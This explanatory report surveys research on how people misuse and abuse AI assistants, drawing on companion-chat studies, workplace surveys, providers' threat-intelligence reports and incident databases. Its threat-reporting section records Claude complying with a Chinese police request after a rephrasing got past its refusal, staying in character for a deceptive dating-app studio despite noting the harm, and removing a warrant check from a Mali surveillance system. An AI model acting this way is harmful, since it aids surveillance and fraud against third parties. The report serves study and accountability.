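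Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the trials in which people preferred a flattering assistant. In a separate set of 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed.

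The study covers only part of the grid. The first model removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so abuse is missing. Deskilling is mostly missing too, because the researchers count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to perceive the world accurately or act on their values. They rate dependence separately, and grouped 3,850 conversations (about one in 400 of the sample) with a moderate or severe form of it. In about a quarter of those, the user appeared to have no working support from other people.

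### Reliance and over-reliance on AI companions

People can rely on an AI companion for comfort without being harmed, so a count of dependent users needs to distinguish reliance from harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and over-reliance as emotional reliance that grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. The researchers record harm separately, and only if something in the conversation links it to the AI. Without other evidence, a user's mention of losing a job doesn't qualify, but a user's statement that the companion made them doubt their own judgement does, as what the researchers call relational harm.

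The study used chats that adult users of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, donated for research. Removing transcripts that were purely fictional role-play left 114 from 110 people. Between three and five people coded each transcript for 14 behaviours and 35 kinds of harm.

| | Transcripts | Share of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one behaviour related to over-reliance | 72 | 63.2% |
| User treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
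| User seeks comfort from the AI itself | 16 | 14.0% |
| User says they don't need to talk to others | 5 | 4.4% |
| User returns compulsively | 1 | 0.9% |
| At least one harm linked to the AI | 12 | 10.5% |

The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a companion, which is what the apps are for. In one example, a user asked an AI about its life as a spy. The behaviours that most clearly suggest over-reliance were rare, and five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that the coders flagged. The 63% figure should therefore not be reported as the share of companion users who are over-reliant.

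The 10.5% figure is also uncertain. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, even if the donors were typical users, which they may not be. The most common harm was "negative emotions", and some cases were mild. For example, one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and was furious when it replied by asking his name. Among the more serious cases, the coders recorded one divorce.

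The chat histories may be too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. Only 63 people's chats had usable timestamps, and half of those spanned about two and a half hours or less, which isn't long enough to show a habit of compulsive return. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against treating the behaviours as causes, since lonely or distressed people may both rely on a companion more and feel worse.

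They tested whether language models could detect the behaviours automatically, and found a satisfactory method for 12 of the 14. But one in five test messages was a true example. The proportion would be far lower on a real platform, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem, for the same reason as in OpenAI's estimates.

### Unchecked work

Surveys are more useful for the workplace, because an employee knows whether they checked an answer and a provider doesn't. The largest is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Among employees who used AI at work:

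- 66% had relied on its output without evaluating whether it was accurate
- 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own
- 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.

These figures are shares of people, not of tasks, so an employee who once sent an unchecked email counts the same as one who never checks anything. Some unchecked use, such as a lunch invitation, isn't misuse. The survey also doesn't measure how many mistakes AI prevented. Hidden use is the most serious of the three for a firm, because a manager who doesn't know that an assistant wrote a report has no reason to arrange a check. People may under-report conduct that could get them into trouble, so the true figure could be higher.

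*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of their use of generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Automation bias could explain this, but so could sensible behaviour, since people have less need to check an assistant's work on tasks it does reliably, such as fixing commas.

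Careless use often creates extra work for colleagues. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 American office workers, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance. In the grid, this is misuse by a business, and the colleague is a third party. But the estimate depends on recipients guessing correctly that AI was involved, and people wrote padded reports long before ChatGPT. A fairer measure would compare the time lost to bad work before and after a firm adopted assistants.

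### Why correlations can't settle the cause

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored much lower on critical thinking. The correlation was −0.68, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Headlines often treated this as proof that using AI makes people worse at critical thinking.

The correlation of −0.68 is suspiciously large. If it came from comparing two equal groups, it would correspond to an effect size of about 1.9, more than nine times the 0.2 that the larger trials suggest for brief use. Years of heavy use could do more damage than an hour in an experiment, but other explanations are at least as likely. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI to avoid it. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, so age may account for some of the link. The survey also relied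 partly on people's own accounts of how they think, and people who describe themselves as careful thinkers may be reluctant to admit that they rely heavily on ChatGPT.

Research on loneliness has the same difficulty. The four-week ChatGPT trial found a link with heavy use, but this doesn't show whether the use or the loneliness came first. The New York Times reports that the researchers also analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) combines a survey with donated chats, so it doesn't rely only on people's estimates of how long they spend, which tend to be inaccurate. Better measurement of use still doesn't show which came first.

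### Where records and surveys disagree

The figures appear to conflict most on emotional use. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Gizmodo cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity that studies children's media, in which about one in three teenagers used AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Nguyen and colleagues cite other recent American surveys with lower figures. In these, 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, while 10% of adults use them for support and 4% for companionship.

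Much of the gap between the surveys probably comes from wording, because "social interaction" can include practising a conversation or chatting for fun. The surveys and the usage records can both be right, because the surveys count people and the records count messages. Suppose 100 teenagers each send 50 messages a week, and 12 of them each send eight of those messages about their feelings. Then 12% of the teenagers use the assistant for support, but only 1.9% of the messages (96 of 5,000) are about feelings.

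Sources on careless work disagree because they count different things as a problem. In a survey, two thirds of employees who use AI admitted to relying on output they hadn't checked, while Sharma and colleagues rate software conversations as very low in risk. They were looking for distorted beliefs and values, so a programmer pasting in untested code would hardly affect their rating. The survey is the better guide to misuse by businesses, despite its flaws.

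Neither usage records nor surveys reveal much about governments. Sharma and colleagues mention a report that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use assistants to write speeches, but this isn't evidence of harm. Researchers could survey civil servants about how often they check an assistant's output, but officials have obvious reasons to say they always do. A public agency could learn more from its own files by drawing a random sample of decisions and checking whether the official opened the documents that the assistant summarized.

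## What AI companies find when they investigate abuse

Surveys are of little use for studying abuse, because fraudsters and secret police have good reason to lie. Providers have better evidence, since people who abuse an assistant usually leave a record on the provider's systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have investigators who look for hostile activity and publish some of what they find. The companies mostly call this activity "misuse", as security researchers do, but most of it counts as abuse in the grid.

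### From a suspicious account to a ban

An investigation usually starts with an automated flag or a tip from outside the company. Classifiers flag suspicious requests, and other software looks for odd patterns among accounts, such as a group that all connect through the same relay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits a research group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries with alerting the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

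Investigators look at what the accounts did and which ones belong together. Many actors split a project into pieces that each look harmless, so its purpose may become clear only from weeks of conversations. The provider can't track a fake news story once it leaves the platform, so investigators have to search social media or rely on journalists to find out who saw it.

Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts, a step called attribution. They compare language, location, targets and working files with what is publicly known about a group. Users sometimes reveal who they are, as when staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies disguised their location but repeatedly named their employers to Claude. Because the evidence varies in quality, investigators state how confident they are in their conclusions. Anthropic has high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to Iranian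 domestic security units, but only low confidence that the person seeking informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Finally, the provider bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers to catch similar behaviour, and may share its findings with other companies and the authorities. Bans often interrupt abuse only briefly. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news for rural voters. Anthropic banned a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days.

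### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors include criminals, commercial spyware vendors, suspected state groups, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Nearly all used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, appear in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

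The report has seven harm areas:

| Harm area | An example that Anthropic gives | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Suspected Russian state hackers spied on Ukrainian officials and drone makers | Abuse by a government |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites | Abuse by a business |
| Surveillance | Chinese police and security offices tracked dissidents | Abuse by a government |
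| Scams and fraud | A studio passed off AI personas as people on dating apps | Abuse by a business |
| Biological misuse | Researchers planned work on dangerous viruses | Unclear |
| Conventional weapons | A group in northern Yemen worked on guided missiles | Unclear |
| Distillation | Chinese AI companies copied Claude's abilities | Mostly outside the grid |

The biology cases show that what a company calls misuse can include more than abuse. Anthropic banned accounts that had evaded its regional restrictions, but it describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Research on how a virus evades the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The weapons cases are also hard to classify, because states may lawfully develop weapons and Anthropic does not say who the Yemeni group was working for. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently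 without success.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Covert distillation mainly hurts the provider's business, so most of it falls outside the grid. But Anthropic also accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. If the accusation is correct, the forwarding is abuse by a business, because those customers thought they were using a different model and had their private data exposed to a foreign company.

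Anthropic judges uplift, meaning what an actor gains from the assistant, by speed, scale and depth. In an example of speed, criminals took about three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems. Scale is how many targets an operator can handle at once. Depth is the vaguest of the three, and seems to mean how far an actor can get into a target's systems or into a specialist subject. Unlike the laboratory trials, these investigations have no comparison group, so investigators estimate what the same people would have managed without Claude.

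### A hacker, a dating-app studio and a police bureau

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. One set of stolen data contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and another included student applications from minors. The hacker then had Claude help build a search engine that combined this material with older leaks, for a total of tens of millions of rows, and published it so that visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

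Claude supplied engineering labour that let one person build something that would ordinarily take a team, although leaked data and search engines existed long before it. The people in the database bear most of the harm, because anyone who dislikes their politics can now find them. Anthropic does not report whether anyone has been threatened as a result. The campaign also ran for a month on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners were victims too.

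The clearest case of abuse by a business involves a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas, with Claude generating most of their conversation. Gig workers supplied the rest and handled video calls to make the apps seem genuine. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found about 2.36 million messages and more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

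Claude wrote up to 94 messages per customer for the studio. A worker who wrote one message a minute for 40 hours a week would produce 4,800 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed roughly 490 full-time writers to match Claude's output. People ran dating scams long before AI, and the studio's gain from using Claude was mostly the wages it saved. The customers lost money and confided in people who did not exist, and some of them disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic explains that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and that no single chat showed signs of the deception.

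Anthropic describes three linked operations in which people associated with Chinese police and state security used Claude for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber-police unit automated its daily reports on politically sensitive posts. A local state security bureau profiled activists abroad, asked for details of events such as a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote up its procedure as a manual for colleagues. In the third operation, someone at a police academy obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting them on their way to file a complaint, questioning them coercively or monitoring them closely.

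Claude refused the request that led to the list of ten citizens, then complied when the user rephrased it. In another operation, it complied across many sessions. Chinese law may well permit some of this work, but marking peaceful complainants for coercion is knowingly harming them, so it counts as abuse in the grid whether or not it is legal. Claude gave the offices summaries, translations and formatted reports that analysts could have written more slowly. Whether the police acted on this material is unknown, and the ten may already have been on a list.

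### Where the companies agree

In their reports, the companies broadly agree that assistants save labour in operations people already knew how to run. In Anthropic's hacking cases, people used familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, but AI let them do so with less work. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI similarly makes surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also listed "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

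OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that abusers rarely rely on one product. It describes actors who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and who may use different AI models at different stages. The dating studio also used several models, with Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Each provider therefore sees only part of many operations.

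AI assistants can help propagandists write faster, but they don't provide an audience, which propagandists, unlike the researchers in the persuasion trials, have to find for themselves. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and state broadcasters that already had listeners reached the widest real audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) places two Chinese campaigns in the lowest of the six categories of the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far such content spreads. A Russian campaign built around a supposed Israeli think tank was much more elaborate but also seems to have reached few people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

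In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that it placed in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents. Much of the published material was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operation probably owed more of its success to deceived staff than to AI-written text, and some of the evidence for that success is what the operators told their superior.

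### What has changed since 2025

AI has changed hacking more than propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that actors were fitting AI into their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". A month later, Anthropic disclosed what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried about 30 targets and succeeded with a few.

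By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same approach among criminals and lone activists as well as states. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Google saw a similar shift. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running, and by May 2026 the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use. Google also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a way of exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

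CyberScoop goes a little too far in summarising Anthropic's findings as showing that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. State services still have money, patience and people on the ground, and Anthropic's evidence concerns criminals who succeeded often enough to be worth writing about. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is a poor measure of the damage.

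Anthropic describes Russian-speaking hackers who used compromised hotel internet services to reach people connected with Ukraine, and notes that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. Microsoft's report is a rare outside check. It supports the claim that the attacks took place, but does not show how much Claude contributed to them.

### Chosen cases, uncertain culprits and commercial interests

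Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how common abuse is or which kind is most common. Four of the surveillance cases involve China and one involves Mali. China may do more of this surveillance, but Anthropic may also search harder for Chinese users, whom it doesn't allow on its service.

Counts of banned accounts are less selective. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malicious software. But the figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may miss careful abusers and can count one person dozens of times.

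It can be unclear who is responsible even when the abuse is obvious. Someone using a stolen access key looks at first like its owner. Anthropic says that a user's skill is no longer a clue to whether a state is involved. OpenAI found users whose vocabulary matched that of China's public security system, but could not establish where they worked. Outsiders cannot check most of these judgements because the conversations are private, but they can check some of what happened elsewhere, such as the fake websites that Anthropic lists. One of Anthropic's surveillance cases, involving a commercial vendor called S2T, also closely matches a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories exposed in 2023.

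When it is unclear who ran an operation, it can also be unclear whether to classify it as abuse by a business, a government or both. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor rather than a state body ran one of the Chinese monitoring operations. If so, a business abused Claude on behalf of a government, and the case belongs in both categories. If the operator was actually a police office, the case is only government abuse.

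Providers also have commercial reasons for what they publish. WDBO notes that Anthropic's report came out while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. Several of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation are its competitors. In June, OpenAI devoted a full report to campaigns against OpenAI itself and against data centres, which it needs, although it found that the campaigns had reached hardly anyone. Alarming claims that an assistant can replace a team of hackers also advertise the product.

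Self-interest is a weaker reason to doubt what companies admit about their own failures. Anthropic gains little by disclosing that Claude gave in to a rephrased request from the Chinese police, or that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software in Iran. Claims about how much AI helped the abusers deserve more caution. Anthropic writes that a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Its detailed account describes one operator doing a team's work, but gives no figures for the earlier teams' output or the quality of the new reports.

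### Government uses that would never appear

A government that runs a model on its own computers leaves no record with any provider. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part of the system that compiles files on individuals. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it. If the consultant had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would not have known about the system.

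Such cases may be common. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that officials can run themselves. Klein told Axios that some abusers switch to open models when Claude becomes too much trouble. Some business customers also have agreements that the provider will not keep their conversations, and Anthropic found resellers using these agreements to hide what their users were doing.

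The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude give some idea of what providers normally miss. According to Anthropic, engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek. A user probably linked to China's army thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi to analyze video from hundreds of cameras and judge whether one person was behaving abnormally. Both requests would ordinarily have stayed inside China, and reached Claude only because the Chinese companies forwarded them.

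A provider's abuse reports also leave out uses that the provider permits. No case in Anthropic's report involves a United States government agency, but this doesn't show that American agencies never abuse assistants. A Chinese or Iranian official breaks Anthropic's rules just by using Claude, whereas an American agency can be a paying customer. If the agency's contract allows a kind of surveillance, Anthropic has no violation to investigate, even if the people being watched would call it abuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns what limits a provider may impose on such a customer. Secrecy could hide other cases, since a provider that found abuse on a classified system might not be free to publish it.

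Threat investigators also look for hostile intent, so they have no reason to notice governments that use assistants carelessly or too much. A benefits office that refuses claims based on unchecked AI summaries sends ordinary requests from an ordinary account. A claimant's appeal, a journalist or an auditor is more likely to reveal its errors.

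## What incident databases count and what they miss

When an appeal or a newspaper story exposes a government's careless use of AI, someone may add the case to a public incident database. These databases are the main source for counts of actual harm. But people mostly record events that are public, sudden and obviously connected with AI, so the counts cover some categories of harm better than others.

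### How an event gets into a database

Li and colleagues name three databases that researchers commonly use:

- The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and from experts, and reviewers check them by hand.
- The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on manual review. It defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.
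- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories automatically and uses language models to sort them. It also covers hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm but didn't.

Automation makes a big difference to the totals. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, put the OECD monitor at more than 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database at just over 1,600 reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three sources, dropped OECD entries in which nobody was harmed or AI played no part, and merged records of the same event. That left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, so only some concern assistants.

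A long episode counts as one incident, along with any lawsuits and fines that follow. One lawyer's filing of invented cases would therefore add as much to the total as the dating-app studio that deceived at least 25,000 people. Allmendinger and colleagues kept two records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event, because a wrong merger would erase a real incident, so their total probably includes some duplicates.

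Researchers then code each incident by answering fixed questions about it, such as who was harmed and how. In Li and colleagues' study, two people coded the incidents separately and discussed every disagreement. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read every record and the articles it cited, and quote the words that supported each answer. On 100 incidents, the model's answers closely matched a person's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

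Coders can agree on how to classify a news story that is untrue. Allmendinger and colleagues count harms alleged in lawsuits as reported harms. Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when facts were missing. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed the decision was wrong.

Some categories also depend on how much a journalist could find out. Under the rules Allmendinger and colleagues used, a fake political video is malicious use if a campaign, state or named political group made or spread it. A single fake whose maker nobody has identified is "false or misleading information". A reporter who finds out who made a fake could therefore raise the count of malicious use, even if people's behavior hasn't changed.

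### Early cases of deliberate misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* is an early study of deliberate misuse, most of which counts as abuse in the grid. It also covers attacks on AI systems themselves. The researchers collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using their own searches and a tool that monitors news and social media.

They sorted the cases by tactic. The most common was impersonation, in which someone poses as a real person, often with a cloned voice or fake video. Others included "sockpuppeting" (running invented personas), falsifying evidence, making sexual images of people without their consent, and producing content in bulk. Each case could involve several tactics, and the researchers linked 249 uses of a tactic to a goal:

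| Goal | Uses of a tactic | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 66 | 27% |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 15% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1% |
| Everything else | 31 | 12% |

The main finding was that most cases required little technical skill. Nearly nine in ten relied on things the tools could readily do, such as producing a realistic face, rather than on breaking into the tools. Almost all the attacks on AI systems were demonstrations by researchers, and only two were real attempts to compromise one. Impersonation and forgery are much older than AI, but the new tools made them easy enough for many more people to try.

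The low figure for cyberattacks is probably misleading. AI companies have since found a great deal of hacking done with their assistants. Part of the difference is that assistants have become much better at hacking, but journalists can also recognize a fake video of a politician far more easily than they can tell whether AI wrote a malicious program. *Generative AI Misuse* acknowledges that covert attacks may be missing for this reason. The study is still a useful record of what the public noticed in 2023 and early 2024.

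### Who caused the harm and who suffered it

Li and colleagues examined all 499 incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, including accidents as well as deliberate acts, and recorded what had gone wrong. In 301 of them (60%), how someone used the system was at least part of the problem.

| Problem with use | Incidents | Share of 499 | Place in the grid |
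|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% | Abuse |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% | Abuse, misuse or neither |
| Improper use | 23 | 5% | Misuse |
| Contested use | 7 | 1% | Unclear |

The rows add up to more than 301 because some incidents had more than one problem. "Improper use" means using AI for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards, without properly reviewing the result. "Contested use" means that nobody could establish whether AI was involved, as when a teacher wrongly accuses a student of using it.

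Undisclosed or unwelcome use is the hardest category to place in the grid because it covers any use of AI where people expected human skill, labour or creativity. A student who secretly submits an AI-written essay knowingly deceives the school, which is abuse in the grid, though a mild case. A publisher that openly puts an AI picture on a book cover may annoy artists without deceiving anyone. Li and colleagues also found "overburdening ecosystems", a harm missing from earlier taxonomies. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped taking submissions online.

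Malicious uses outnumber improper ones in the databases by almost nine to one, but this doesn't show that people abuse AI more often than they use it carelessly. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, two thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it. Most of those lapses did no visible harm or embarrassed only people who had good reason to keep quiet. Li and colleagues themselves warn that people may conceal unsanctioned use at work, so it could be common but rarely appear in the databases.

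The 40% figure may also be too high for assistants that mainly write text. Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved text alone. Malicious use was the most common problem with images, audio and video, largely because of deepfakes. Invented facts were a prominent problem with text. Many assistants can now make images, but someone cloning a voice for a scam may well use a specialised tool.

Most of the harm fell on third parties. "Autonomy" harms, which were the most common type and often involved impersonation, affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Users suffered more from invented facts. Testing a model's factual accuracy therefore mainly protects its users and does little for people shown in fake videos.

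An earlier study found the opposite. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez and colleagues analysed 639 incidents across all kinds of AI in 2024 and found that the great majority harmed the user and most of the harm wasn't malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of technology. When a car's self-driving software fails, the driver is among the first to get hurt, whereas a fake video does harm by working as its maker intended, and the victim may never have used the software. *Not My Voice!*, the study of AI speech generators, also found that most harms affected people other than the user.

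This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in method, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents while Li and colleagues did it by hand. The teams may also have disagreed about who counts as "interacting" with an AI system, for instance whether a job applicant rejected by a program does. One team could measure how much of the contrast is due to the technology by coding both sets of incidents by the same rules.

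### What companies tell their investors

Journalists and the public supply most incident reports, so Allmendinger and colleagues looked at what companies themselves disclose. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in an incident. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after.

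They sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 subdomains of MIT's AI Risk Repository, then checked for matches:

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include wrong answers, breakdowns and attacks on the AI system. They did so for only four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving harms to society, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to the supply of reliable information.

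Chance doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society matched a type of risk the company had already disclosed, compared with 1% in the actual data. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, had previously disclosed the type of risk for 66% of its system failures but for none of its harms to society.

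The size of the gap depends on how strict the matching is. If a filing that mentions any harm from AI counts as disclosure, companies disclosed 80% of system failures and 67% of harms to society. But that standard is so generous that a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as disclosing mass surveillance. Even the stricter matching is lenient, since nearly half of the valid matches in a sample relied on general statements such as "AI algorithms may be flawed".

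Companies themselves disclosed only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Most companies left their warnings unchanged or revised them only in general terms. Unless new mandatory reporting rules change this, outsiders must discover nearly all the incidents that enter the databases.

The pattern probably exists because these filings are meant to protect investors. A faulty product can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, but nobody in particular can sue over a general decline in trust. Fraud fits this explanation fairly well. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and American law largely shields the platform from liability for other people's content. But the data cover disclosures, not costs, so some companies may have suffered losses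 they didn't mention.

Disclosure is improving for many risks. Companies never disclosed the type of risk involved in 68% of incidents in 2022, but that share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. Disclosure of over-reliance is in between and varies by company. Tesla warns investors about drivers who trust its driver-assistance features too much, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap say little about users who rely too much on their chatbots.

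### How linking incidents to companies hides abuse

The same research contains a good example of a selection effect, in which the way people choose their data changes the answer. To compare incidents with filings, Allmendinger and colleagues could use only those they could tie to a company that files with the SEC. This changed the mix of harms:

| | All incidents | Incidents matched to filings |
|---|---|---|
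| Total | 9,001 | 1,901 |
| "Malicious actors and misuse" | 3,828 (43%) | About 150 (8%) |
| "AI system safety, failures and limitations" | About 1,170 (13%) | About 570 (30%) |

About 4% of malicious-use incidents stayed in the matched sample (150 of 3,828), compared with about 49% of safety failures (570 of 1,170). Malicious use is more than three times as common as safety failures in the full set, but among the matched incidents, safety failures are almost four times as common as malicious use.

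The sample leaves out most malicious incidents, in large part because the records for 1,706 of the 3,828 identify no organisation that provided or used the system. Reporters can usually name the carmaker after a crash, but they may never learn which program a fraudster used to clone a voice. Only about 7% of the other 2,122 malicious incidents are in the sample. Some are excluded because the organisation isn't listed in the United States. The researchers linked OpenAI, which is privately owned, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

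The 43% isn't the true share of malicious use either, because the full set depends on what the news covers. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and the harms that journalists choose to report. A database can show that a kind of harm happens and how, but it can't show how common that harm is compared with others unless people are equally likely to report them all.

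### Harms that happen slowly

Small differences in reporting would matter little, but the differences are probably enormous. The number of recorded incidents is:

recorded incidents = actual harms × share that anyone records

An incident database can make a common harm look rare if few cases of it are recorded. Suppose that in one year 500 companies lose money to deepfake fraud and 10,000 employees lose a skill they need. If one in ten frauds reaches a database but only one in 10,000 lost skills does, the database will contain 50 frauds and one case of deskilling, even though deskilling was 20 times as common. These numbers are invented, but readers could not detect such a distortion from the database alone.

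Deskilling has no clear date, and the person may not notice it, just as the Turkish students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. Someone who does notice may blame age or lack of practice, and is unlikely to contact a newspaper. Li and colleagues also avoided guessing at long-term effects when they coded incidents, so they would count a case that hinted at gradual harm only for its immediate damage.

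Better scoring of individual incidents can't capture harms that are small for each person but large in total. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a system in which a language model rates every incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, including psychological and "epistemic harm", from "negligible" to "catastrophic". But it rates one incident at a time. If ten million people each became slightly worse at writing, every case would be negligible, and no entry would represent the total. MIT warns that the scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

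### What people report on Reddit

Researchers can find such harms where people describe their own lives. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, searched 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums on the discussion site Reddit, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, build a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from those posts, and assign each post to one or more of them.

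More than 70% of the Reddit posts were about harm to the person writing, whereas most incidents in the study by Li and colleagues harmed third parties. Both results partly reflect who does the reporting, since people on Reddit write about their own problems and journalists prefer stories with a victim and a culprit.

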